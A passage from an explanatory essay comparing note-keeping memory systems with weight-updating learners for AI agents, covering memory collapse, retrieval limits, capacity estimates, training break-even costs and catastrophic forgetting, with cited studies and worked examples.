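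The new questions are a better test. The gain on GAIA is about nine questions out of 65, so luck could account for part of it. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is about 71 questions out of 342, which is hard to attribute to luck. But the comparison system also retrieves skills and collects feedback, and lacks only the ability to rewrite skills or add new ones. The experiment therefore shows that revising a memory is better than leaving it unchanged, but not how much better the system is than the same model with no memory.

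Transfer depended on how similar the new questions were to the old ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the system often reused a skill from one biology question on biology questions it hadn't seen, which is more than recall. On GAIA, most of the skills it had improved in training went unused in the test because no test question was similar enough. That makes the GAIA gain somewhat puzzling, though the general tips may explain some of it.

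Training the router changed weights outside the language model, but this apparently contributed little to the improvement. In a separate test, the system solved 80% of tasks with the trained router, 79% with the same search model before that training, and 50% with plain keyword search.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the first round of retries brought the largest gain and later rounds brought less. *Memento-Skills* explains this with a bound from the theory behind the system:

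$$\text{gap} \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bigl(\varepsilon_{\text{LLM}}(r_M) + \delta_M\bigr)$$

The gap is the difference between the best possible performance and the system's. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The radius $r_M$ is the farthest a task can be from the nearest stored skill, $\varepsilon_{\text{LLM}}$ is the model's error when it applies a skill to a task that far away, and $\delta_M$ is the error from poor retrieval. New skills fill the spaces between old ones, so both errors shrink until little space remains.

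The bound is quite loose. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor in front is 200, but the total rewards from any two ways of acting can differ by at most 20. The bound is therefore informative only when the two errors add up to less than 0.1. It explains a plateau on a fixed range of tasks but gives no reason to expect improvement outside that range.

### Choosing cases by how well they worked

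*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes an agent that adds to its memory without rewriting it. The agent stores each experience, whether a success or a failure, as a case that records the situation, what the agent did and how well it went. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 makes the plans and a second frozen model carries them out. The agent improves by collecting more cases and by getting better at choosing which one to reread.

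It estimates the value of a case $c$ in the present situation $s$ from the occasions when it used that case before:

$$Q(s,c) = \frac{\sum_i k(s,s_i)\,Q_i}{\sum_i k(s,s_i)}$$

Here $s_i$ is an earlier situation, $Q_i$ is how well things went then, and $k$ measures how similar that situation is to the present one. This has the same form as the kernel smoother in Hsu and Lai's construction. Suppose the billing assistant has used its ledger case three times, with results of 1, 1 and 0. If the similarities to the present request are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the case's value is 1.4/1.5, or about 0.93. If the request instead resembles the failure, with similarities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the value is only 0.2, and the assistant will probably reread something else.

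Zhou and colleagues report that the case memory added between 4.7 and 9.6 percentage points on tasks outside the range the agent had learned from. This is better evidence of transfer than the GAIA result. But although the language models are frozen, the similarity measure $k$, which determines what they read from memory, is a neural network whose weights gradient descent keeps updating while the agent works.

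### Notes that collapse

An agent's notes accumulate and eventually need tidying. In a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, the language model rewrites all its notes at each step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tracked these notes on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate everyday applications such as email. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same agent scored without notes.

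Their own method, ACE, keeps the notes as separate items and never rewrites the whole text. Each item has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, the model works out in one call what went right or wrong, and in another it drafts a few new items. An ordinary program then adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates. A bad step can therefore add a bad item, but it can't erase the rest of the notes.

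They then tested the methods on a series of tasks, scoring each task before the agent could learn from it. Averaged over easier and harder tasks, the frozen DeepSeek-V3.1 model scored 42.4% without notes. ACE raised this to 56.1% when it started with no notes, and to 59.5% when it started with notes from separate training tasks. The agent had no reference answers, but it could see whether its code ran. Dynamic Cheatsheet, whose notes are liable to collapse, still scored 51.9%, much better than the model without notes.

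Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with short, general ones. Patel puts more weight on compression. Detailed notes suit the AppWorld tasks, because an agent either knows how an application's commands work or it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues accept that some tasks need only brief instructions, and that a number puzzle with a fixed strategy may need only a single rule.

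Bad notes could come from bad experience or from rewriting the notes too often. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) separates these causes by giving a model the same records of past attempts in different ways. The model writes its notes from all the records at once, separately for each type of task, or batch by batch, updating them as a working agent would. Because the records are the same, a worse result from the batches would have to come from the updating. The paper concludes that continuous updating does make useful notes faulty.

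When a language model keeps condensing its notes, they first become more useful and then become worse than having no notes. Ding and colleagues describe this as the starkest result among the experiments they survey on whether memory helps. The damage grows as the model writes more, and it doesn't depend on any one bad entry.

### Keeping the memory and wiping it

A rising score can also have causes unrelated to memory. The later tasks may be easier, or the agent may do better because it reads more text and computes for longer. The matched comparison in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* is a way to check. At some point $t$ in a series of tasks, researchers run the agent twice on the same questions, once with its memory kept and once with it wiped, and subtract:

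$$\Delta P_t = P_{\text{stateful}}(t) - P_{\text{reset}}(t)$$

Both runs should use the same model, tools, amount of text and computation. Further comparisons rule out other explanations. If an agent with its whole history in the context does just as well, the notes helped only by supplying more text, which can be done more simply. If an agent with a fixed set of documents does just as well, the note-keeping agent gained nothing from collecting experience.

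The test also separates four conditions that a lesson must meet to work. The lesson has to be in the store, retrieval has to find it, the model has to use it, and using it has to improve the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ledger note is still in the store 95% of the time, retrieval finds it 80% of the time, the model uses it half the time, and the code is right 90% of the time when the model uses it. The lesson then works 34% of the time. Perfect retrieval would raise this to only 43%, while always using the retrieved note would raise it to 68%.

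Using the note only half the time is realistic for a weak model. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents that call tools often had the correct fact in their context but didn't act on it. In a pilot with GPT-4.1 mini, this happened 45% to 53% of the time, depending on the memory system. A stronger model may do better, but Zhong and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-5.1, which could list the local rules in a document and still break them.

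*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also reports results from this test. A frozen Qwen model with 30 billion weights used a memory system called Mem0 to take notes on a series of training dialogues. At several points it answered the same 50 questions with its notes and without them. After 64 dialogues the notes raised its score by 7.1 points. After 128 they lowered it by 10.4, and after 256 by 13.9.

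The store levelled off at 3,858 tokens, well below its limit of 8,192. Tidying the notes every 16 or 64 dialogues cut this to about 1,800 tokens, but the final effect was still negative. These results are limited evidence, because they come from one modest model, one memory system and 50 questions, with a language model as the marker. Mem0 also kept writing notes during the test. Still, the result after 64 dialogues would have looked like a success.

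### Curves that keep rising

Other long runs look better. In *MemGuard* (2026), each agent used one memory for a whole series of tasks, without resetting it. The success curves rose towards the end of the series while the attempts got shorter, so the agents weren't succeeding by trying for longer.

However, these curves show cumulative averages, which can keep rising after the agent has stopped improving. If an agent succeeds on 40% of the first fifth of its tasks and on 60% of all the others, its cumulative average at the five checkpoints is 40%, 50%, 53%, 55% and 56%. The average keeps rising even though the agent learned nothing after the first fifth. A plot of the success rate within each fifth would show the plateau.

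*AdMem* (2026) describes an agent that kept its memory while going once through a varied set of tasks, including text games and web research. The researchers also had it repeat the whole set several times. They conclude that long-term memory improves performance over long runs when similar situations recur. This fits the contrast between GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, and it suggests that some of the disagreement about memory systems comes from differences in how often tasks repeat within a test. Ding and colleagues mention a benchmark that controls how often old lessons can be reused, and it reveals harm from memory that an ordinary series of tasks hides.

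The billing assistant's work would probably repeat enough for notes to help, but it would also change more over six months than a benchmark does. It is hard to guess what state the notes would be in by then, since one experiment showed a steady rise and another a collapse.

### Wrong lessons

An agent that writes its own notes can also teach itself mistakes. Suppose the billing assistant fixes a failing test by rounding an amount up, and the test passes by coincidence. It writes "round invoice amounts up to the next cent" in its file and follows the rule in later sessions. Customers pay a fraction of a cent too much and nobody complains, so every invoice looks like more evidence for the rule. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this memory pollution, and recommends that each note include where it came from and when it applies.

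How well agents avoid polluting their notes depends on the feedback they get. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on two financial tasks, with and without the correct answers as feedback. The frozen model scored 70.7% at labelling terms in company reports. ACE raised this to 76.7% with the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% without them. On the other task, calculating with financial formulas, ACE raised the score from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the answers. Zhang and colleagues blame the losses on misleading signals that get into the notes. They also report that ACE tolerates a good deal of bad reflection, and scores below the original model only if every update is adversarial.

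A learner that trains its weights on its own wrong conclusions would have the same trouble. The error would be harder to remove from the weights than from the assistant's file, where an engineer who finds the rounding rule can delete it.

Correct notes also do harm when a model applies them to the wrong task. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, raw records of earlier attempts have made agents worse at later tasks in cases where general lessons didn't. The harm was mostly on tasks that the agent couldn't solve without memory. This can be reconciled with the evidence that condensing notes ruins them, provided the agent keeps the raw records as evidence and uses the lessons for new kinds of work. The agents in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* have separate stores for records and lessons.

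### What Astra kept between moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model won 60% of the games. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested one OpenAI model with two harnesses, which are the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. Its September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave very different sets of scores for the two harnesses.

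| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness in more detail, as it was in July. After each action, that harness discarded the model's private reasoning, which is the text it writes to work through a problem before it replies. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages too. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next and replaces an overlong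 history with a summary (compaction). The model's weights are the same with both harnesses, and ARC Prize doesn't describe either one as carrying anything over from one game to the next.

Since the model and the games are the same, nearly all of the gap probably comes from how much of its earlier work the model could still consult. It is harder to say which part of that work mattered. The scores with no reasoning effort are a clue. If the model did no private reasoning at that setting, then keeping the reasoning can't explain a rise from 35.2% to 96.7%, and the handling of the history must have done most of it. OpenAI's own experiment doesn't settle this either. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI changed both settings, but OpenAI gives no separate score for each. (It also sells the service that provides them.)

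ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences in the table may be noise. That may be why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Gaps of 36 to 80 points are too large to be noise. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and so credited the new model with a difference that was partly due to memory.

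The Standard harness is closer to the billing assistant's position, because the assistant has only its own notes about Monday. Astra's notes were good by ordinary standards. They tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand the model invented, with lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Even so, the model did much worse with them than with a fuller record of the same game. Patel had complained of a similar problem with Claude Code's summaries.

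The near-perfect scores are still evidence in favor of frozen models. Astra at maximum effort worked out unfamiliar games from its own experience, without changing its weights, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. With a different harness that let it run code, it built a small library for a maze game, starting with a program to find paths and adding others for combat and for moving guards. Byrnes could reply that the games use only basic concepts that any player already has, and that their rules are fixed and few. No one has shown that Astra plays the fiftieth game better because of the first forty-nine. Keeping its notes between games in one run and wiping them in another would test that directly.

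### Training a model to take notes

Writing a useful note is difficult because the model has to work out what it knows from training and what it knows only from the current session, then guess how a fresh copy of itself will interpret one short sentence. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post arguing that notes can replace weight updates in most practical work, suggests using reinforcement learning to teach models this skill. A model would finish a task, then write short notes and longer documentation. Fresh copies would attempt further tasks with that material, and the reward would be their combined score minus a penalty for the length of the notes.

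If the further tasks were all identical to the original, the model could just write down the answer. The post suggests, as a rough guess, that 89% should be similar, 10% quite different and 1% identical. The different tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. The post reports that Claude already does this but the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 does not.

The post's author hadn't tried this, but others have trained parts of such a system. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists AgeMem and UMA, which were trained on the results of later tasks to choose what to store, change or delete. The rules they learned stay fixed while the agent works, so note-taking is one more ability that a frozen system gained in training. The main difficulty is assigning credit, because a note may become useful only months later, and a good final result doesn't show which of hundreds of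 notes was responsible.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* also estimates how long an agent could keep notes before needing to search them. With a context window of a million tokens, half of it reserved for the task, an agent that did ten tasks a day and wrote a thousand tokens of notes on each would fill the other half in 50 days. At a hundred tokens per task, it would take 500 days. By then there would be a new model, which would inherit the notes and condense them. The post accepts that the notes only supply information and that any gain in intelligence would come from the new model. This is close to Byrnes's distinction between information and knowledge, but according to the post, a new model every few months is enough.

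## Storage, retrieval and cost as the memory grows

The estimate that notes can accumulate for 50 days covers only storage space, which is probably the easiest part of the problem. A memory system also has to find the right note, and the model has to process that note again in every session that needs it. Both tasks get harder as notes accumulate. A system that keeps up with a weight-updating learner for a month might therefore need far more computing to keep up for a year, and so fail to meet the grade of equivalence that requires the same learning curve with equal resources.

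### A million tokens in three forms

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a weight can hold by training small models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. If a token carries 17 bits of information and the trained model gives it a probability of one half, the model has stored 16 of them. As the researchers added data, the total stored by each model rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights as 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

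Other estimates are lower. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with a different family of small models and got about 0.8 bits.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits of information. But the model's key-value cache holds 2,048 numbers per token in each of 32 layers, or about 131 kilobytes per token in 16-bit format.

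| Form | Space for a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Text, at 17 bits per token | 2 megabytes |
| Weights, at 3.6 bits per weight | 9 megabytes |
| Key-value cache | 131 gigabytes |

The whole model takes up only 16 gigabytes. The cache is large, but it contains no more information about the ledger than the text does. A memory system can therefore keep its notes as text, the most compact of the three forms, and build a cache only for what it is currently reading, so disk storage is not a serious constraint.

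### Why a small memory has to find patterns

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens it read, so it can't memorise its training text. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace those details with patterns that apply to many passages.

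Suppose a model trains on a million pairs in which the second number is double the first. Each answer takes about 20 bits to record, so memorising them all would take roughly 5.6 million weights. A model with one million weights can't store that much, so it can get every answer right only by finding the rule. A database has room for every pair, so a system that uses one can look up the answers without finding the rule. This supports Patel's argument that people generalise better because they have to compress what they learn.

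But some experience has no pattern. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that if facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false, a system that has to remember nearly all of them needs about one bit per fact, whatever kind of memory it uses. A list of customers' passwords, for example, takes up at least as much room in weights as in a file.

The pressure to compress also depends on the model running out of room. Half a million tokens of notes contain at most 8.5 million bits, which would fill about 2.4 million weights, or 0.03% of an 8-billion-weight model. Training on trillions of tokens has presumably filled the model already, but it could memorise the notes by displacing a tiny fraction of what it has stored. So fine-tuning on a few months of notes may not force the model to learn any rules from them. The fine-tuned model that could complete a sentence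 about a celebrity but not reverse it behaved as one would expect if it had learned no rules.

A memory system can discourage long notes even when it has room for them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a penalty on length, which would reward a model for replacing twenty examples with one rule.

### Stretching the 50 days

The 50-day figure assumes 10,000 tokens of new notes a day. *Prosaic Continual Learning* calls this close to a worst case and questions whether anyone memorises 6,000 words of new information every day. Most notes could be short pointers to documentation on disk, which the model would open only when it needed the details.

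Lengthening the window increases how long it lasts more than proportionally, because the half a million tokens reserved for the task needn't grow with it. With the same reserve, a window of two million tokens would last 150 days, and one of ten million would last 950. Each new model could also delete notes about anything it had since learned in training. The author argues that the plan fails only if four conditions all hold: the job requires several books' worth of information, the model must keep that information in its context, new information arrives faster than windows grow, and future models can neither condense the old notes nor move them to disk.

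That argument about space seems reasonable. But if the billing assistant's notes are on disk, the model has to recognize when to search for them and the search has to find them, whereas notes in the context window are at least already in the model's input.

### Which notes a search can return

Many memory systems search with embeddings. A neural network turns each note into a list of numbers, called a vector, and does the same with the request. The program takes the dot product of the request's vector with each note's vector and returns the notes with the highest scores.

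A vector with too few numbers can't represent every way notes might belong together. In the extreme case, each vector is a single number. If three notes have the values 1, 2 and 3, a request with a positive value ranks them 3, 2, 1, and one with a negative value ranks them 1, 2, 3. A search that returns the top two notes can therefore return 3 and 2 or 1 and 2, but never 1 and 3.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version of this. Let $n$ be the number of documents, $k$ the number that the search returns and $d$ the number of entries in each vector, with all vectors scaled to length one. If every possible set of $k$ documents must be retrievable, and each wanted document must beat every unwanted one by at least $2\gamma$, then

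$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of such sets. The proof works because each set needs its own request vector, these vectors must be some distance apart, and only so many of them fit on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. With a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, returning any two documents takes at least 12 dimensions, and returning any thousand takes at least 3,296. The largest embeddings that researchers use have around 4,096.

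The bound is loose for small sets, so they also looked for the practical limit by letting gradient descent adjust the document and request vectors directly, without using any text. They added documents until it could no longer make every pair retrievable. Extrapolating the resulting curve far beyond these small experiments suggests a limit of about 4 million documents for vectors with 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for those with 4,096. A company has far fewer notes than either limit.

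Real embedding models did far worse. The researchers built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to include even 20% of the correct people in their top hundred results. In a version with only 46 people, no embedding model found both correct people for every question, even with twenty results per question. The theorem can't explain this, because vectors with 12 entries are enough for 46 documents when gradient descent sets them freely. Training an embedding model on similar questions barely helped, so the models have another weakness that we don't understand well.

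Other search methods have different faults. BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. When the researchers replaced the items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the 46-person version fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it had all 46 descriptions in its context, but this approach takes a lot of computation because the model has to read everything.

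LIMIT is deliberately difficult because its queries cover nearly every possible pair among the 46 people. The billing assistant needs only the combinations that come up in billing work. Weller and colleagues say that they can't predict which combinations will fail, and that their theorem doesn't cover searches where some mistakes are allowed.

### Notes that the request does not resemble

Suppose a customer complains that her loyalty points expired early. The cause is a points module that reads amounts from the old ledger and treats tenths of a cent as cents. The ledger note would solve the problem, but it doesn't mention points, customers or expiry dates. The assistant would search for it only after tracing the fault to the ledger, which is much of the work the note could have saved. An experienced engineer might think of the ledger at once because she knows how the modules fit together.

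Searching in several steps solves part of this problem. In *PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites each document as a network of short questions and answers before anyone asks about it. For a question like "When did Lothair II's mother die?", the system first looks up the mother, then uses her name to look up the date. It keeps several candidate answers at each step in case the first is wrong. On six sets of questions, it scored 5% to 7% higher than competing systems and gave the model 2 to 30 times fewer tokens to read. But it plans all the steps in advance from the wording of the question, and nothing in the customer's complaint points to the ledger.

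A model can also run the search itself. A reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* described recursive language models, which receive a long text as a variable in a Python program. The model writes code to search the text and can call itself on pieces of it. This lets the assistant change its search as it learns more about the fault. With GPT-5, the median cost was about the same as for reading the text directly, but it took several times as long.

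### Notes that no longer turn up

Functional forgetting, in which other notes outrank the one the model needs, can get worse quickly as the store grows. Suppose the search returns three notes, and each irrelevant note has an independent 0.1% chance of scoring higher than the one the model needs. With 1,000 irrelevant notes in the store, one outranks the needed note on average, and the search returns the needed note 92% of the time. With 3,000 this falls to 42%, and with 10,000 to 0.3%.

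Reading more notes per request makes up for this. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports a test on long dialogues in which a system could read either 512 or 2,048 tokens of its stored history for each question. Reading the larger amount raised its score by 0.9 points when it had kept an eighth of the history, and by 3.8 points when it had kept all of it. The paper proposes that storage and reading have to grow together, though not necessarily at the same rate, because otherwise one eventually limits the other.

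When a search program stops finding some notes, the loss is easier to reverse than catastrophic forgetting in weights, because a better search program can recover every one of those notes.

### A store that votes on the next word

Nearest-neighbour language models put the store much closer to the model's output. The software runs a frozen model over a large collection of text and saves one entry for each token, with the model's internal vector at that point as the key and the token that came next as the value. When the model later writes, the software finds the entries whose keys are closest to the current vector and lets their values vote on the next token. The final probability is a mixture,

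$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the influence of the store.

*Generalization through Memorization* (2019), which introduced the method, tested whether weights could do the same job as the store. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Mixing in the store lowered perplexity by 1.9, while mixing in a second network that had memorised the same text in its weights lowered it by only 0.1. The store was clearly better for recalling rare names and facts.

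This advantage didn't extend to reasoning. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added stores of up to 610 million tokens to three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One store held mostly news, reviews and Wikipedia text, and the other held mathematics textbooks. Each store improved predictions of text from its own field and worsened them in the other. Scores on simple classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, mostly stayed level or rose slightly.

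On school mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B scored 14.8% alone, 13.5% with the mathematics store and 12.1% with the general one. One question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asked how many instruments there were. The model alone correctly answered 11. The store supplied passages in which a number came next, including one where the number was 10, and the combined system answered 10. This could happen if, for example, the model gave 11 a probability of 50% and 10 a probability of 30%, while the retrieved passages gave 10 a probability of 80% and 11 none. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the mixture would give 10 a probability of 45% and 11 only 35%.

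Better retrieval helped a lot but didn't solve the problem. When Geng and colleagues made sure the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours, Llama 3 8B's score on questions that combine two facts rose from 25% to 50%.

Many of the losses were only a point or two, and the models are small by current standards. The bigger reason for caution is that the retrieved passages never enter these models' context. Each retrieved neighbour only raises the probability of one token. The billing assistant, by contrast, has its note in context and can work out what it implies for a refund. The results are therefore evidence against using a store to correct a model's output directly, but much weaker evidence about a store whose contents the model can reason about.

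### A small model with 54.6 million facts

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models from the start to look facts up. They used another language model to mark the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and copied those facts into a database. In the training text, a sentence about Napoleon's birth contains a query for his date of birth, followed by the answer. The answer doesn't count towards the training loss, so the model learns to write the query but isn't trained to memorise the date.

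| Model | Accuracy of facts in biographies | Completing facts | Questions on obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382 million weights, ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| 382 million weights, with the database | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| The same model without its database | 12.8% | 38.5% | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

The small model came close to one eighteen times its size on two of the tests and easily beat it on the third. On general tests of language understanding, it did about as well as an ordinary model of its own size. Storing more of the facts outside the weights kept improving the results until the database held all of them. The researchers could also make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry.

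The capacity estimates suggest that this works because the model has too few weights to store every fact in the database. The database holds 54.6 million facts. If each takes 30 bits, which is a guess, storing them at 2 bits per weight would take about 820 million weights, more than twice as many as the model has. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need around a trillion weights to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata, even with 100 passes over the data.

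The comparison with Llama 2 makes the small model look somewhat better than it is, because Llama 2 had to answer without looking anything up. An ordinary model of similar size that retrieved Wikipedia articles beat the new kind of model at completing facts, though not on the other two tests. The facts all have the form of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, date of birth, 15 August 1769. Zhao and colleagues say they don't yet know how to move broader kinds of knowledge out of the weights. The results show that storing isolated facts in weights is wasteful, but they don't show where to store broader knowledge, such as an engineer's sense of which modules break together.

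### When training pays for itself

A model with $N$ weights needs about $2Nk$ operations to read $k$ tokens, and training on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$. Suppose that training would make the notes unnecessary. It then pays for itself after $m$ uses, where

$$m \times 2Nk = 6ND, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{3D}{k}$$

The break-even point doesn't depend on the size of the model. If the company trains on a million tokens and this saves reading 10,000 tokens of notes per request, training breaks even after 300 requests, which takes a month at ten requests a day.

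The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Training on each token once is usually not enough to store a fact reliably. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on each fact 100 times to store even 1 bit per weight.

| Case | Tokens trained on | Tokens saved per use | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 1 million | 10,000 | 300 |
| Half a million tokens of notes, read in full each time | 500,000 | 500,000 | 3 |
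| Basic estimate with 100 passes | 100 million | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Basic estimate with cached notes at a tenth of the cost | 1 million | equivalent to 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 passes and cached notes | 100 million | equivalent to 1,000 | 300,000 |

In the second case, the full window from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, training looks likely to save a lot of computation. The formula $2Nk$ understates the computation needed to read so much, because it leaves out comparing each token with the earlier ones. For the last token of a 500,000-token context, Llama 3.1 8B needs about sixteen times as many operations for these comparisons as for everything else. However, at ten requests a day, 30,000 uses take eight years.

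Caching changes the estimate because the software can save the keys and values for the notes after reading them once, then load them in later sessions. The fourth case assumes that this cuts the cost of rereading by 90%. Caching works only if the notes are the same each time and come at the start of the context, since each token's keys and values depend on the text before it. Most of the saving is lost if a search selects the notes again for each request. If the assistant edits a file after every task, the saving is lost from the point of the edit onwards.

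Loading a cache also costs money, because the chip has to read through it for every token the model writes. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* estimated that reading 85 gigabytes of memory a million times costs about $10 on current hardware. At that rate, a 500,000-token cache of 66 gigabytes adds nearly $8 to the cost of writing a million tokens, while a 10,000-token cache adds about 15 cents. This favours keeping a small set of notes in the context and leaving the rest on disk.

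The formula also leaves out some costs of training. A server normally saves money by running many customers' requests through one copy of the weights at once, and a company with its own version loses much of that saving. The company also has to train again whenever the developer releases a better model, whereas text notes carry over. Some of the training may go into preserving old abilities, or into writing out the consequences of each fact so that the model can use that fact in new ways.

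The ledger note is about 20 tokens long. If the company expanded it into 20,000 tokens of examples and consequences and trained the model on them once, it would break even after 3,000 uses, or 300 days at ten requests a day, provided nobody replaced the old ledger before then.

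## What learners that update their weights achieve

The break-even estimates assumed that the company could train the ledger note into its model without damaging anything else it had learned. Existing methods for updating weights don't do this reliably, so a memory system can match them more easily than it could match an ideal learner.

### New facts that damage old answers

Catastrophic forgetting happens because each gradient step is calculated to lower the loss on the current batch, without regard to any other examples. In the layer with two inputs and one output, for example, training on the second example changed the answer to the first from 2 to 3. According to Transformer, researchers first saw the effect in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and it is just as inevitable in today's language models. Developers can reduce it before release by mixing all their training material together,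 but a learner in use gets its experience in whatever order things happen.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. To measure how much the model forgot, they tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, lowered its score by 89%.

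They also tried low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA. This method freezes each original table of weights $W$ and trains two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full table. But the model applies the adapter to every input, so learning new facts can still interfere with old answers. The score fell by 71%.

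The third method, sparse memory fine-tuning, lowered the score by only 11% while learning the new facts at least as well. It needs a model in which a large table of slots replaces one of the feed-forward networks. The table has a million slots, and each token uses only a few dozen of them at a time. For each batch, a program trains the 500 slots that matter most to the new fact and least to everything else. It scores slot $i$ by

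$$\text{score}_i = (\text{share of the batch's lookups}) \times \log\frac{1001}{b_i + 1}$$

where $b_i$ is how many of 1,000 batches of general text also use the slot. Suppose a slot that helps with common grammar gets 2% of the lookups and appears in 900 of the general batches. It scores about 0.002. A slot with 1% of the lookups that appears in only four general batches scores about 0.053, so the program trains that one and leaves the grammar slot alone. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the batch used, catastrophic forgetting came back.

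The method gives part of the network the main advantage of a file, that changing one entry mostly doesn't affect the others. But the developer has to build the slots into the model before its original training, and the test covered only 1,000 facts in a small model. Training on one fact at a time also puts the other two methods at an unusual disadvantage. They learned better from longer documents with varied rewordings, although they still forgot more than this one. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* said that forgetting isn't a problem in practice when someone fine-tunes a local copy on the skills for one workflow, but called the evidence anecdotal.

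### Networks that stop learning

Even a learner that remembered everything could suffer from loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in its ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this decline in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network, even though the later tasks were no harder.

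One cause is that some units in the network stop responding to their inputs. A common type of unit outputs $\max(0, wx + b)$. If training pushes $b$ far enough below zero, the unit outputs 0 for every input it receives. The gradient for its weights is then also zero, so further training can't change them. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks plastic by continually giving new random weights to a small fraction of little-used units.

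Their networks were far smaller than a language model, so it is hard to say how many updates a large model could take before it learned noticeably worse. A frozen model doesn't have this problem because its ability to read notes stays the same, although a note may be harder to find once there are a thousand.

### A model that writes its own training data

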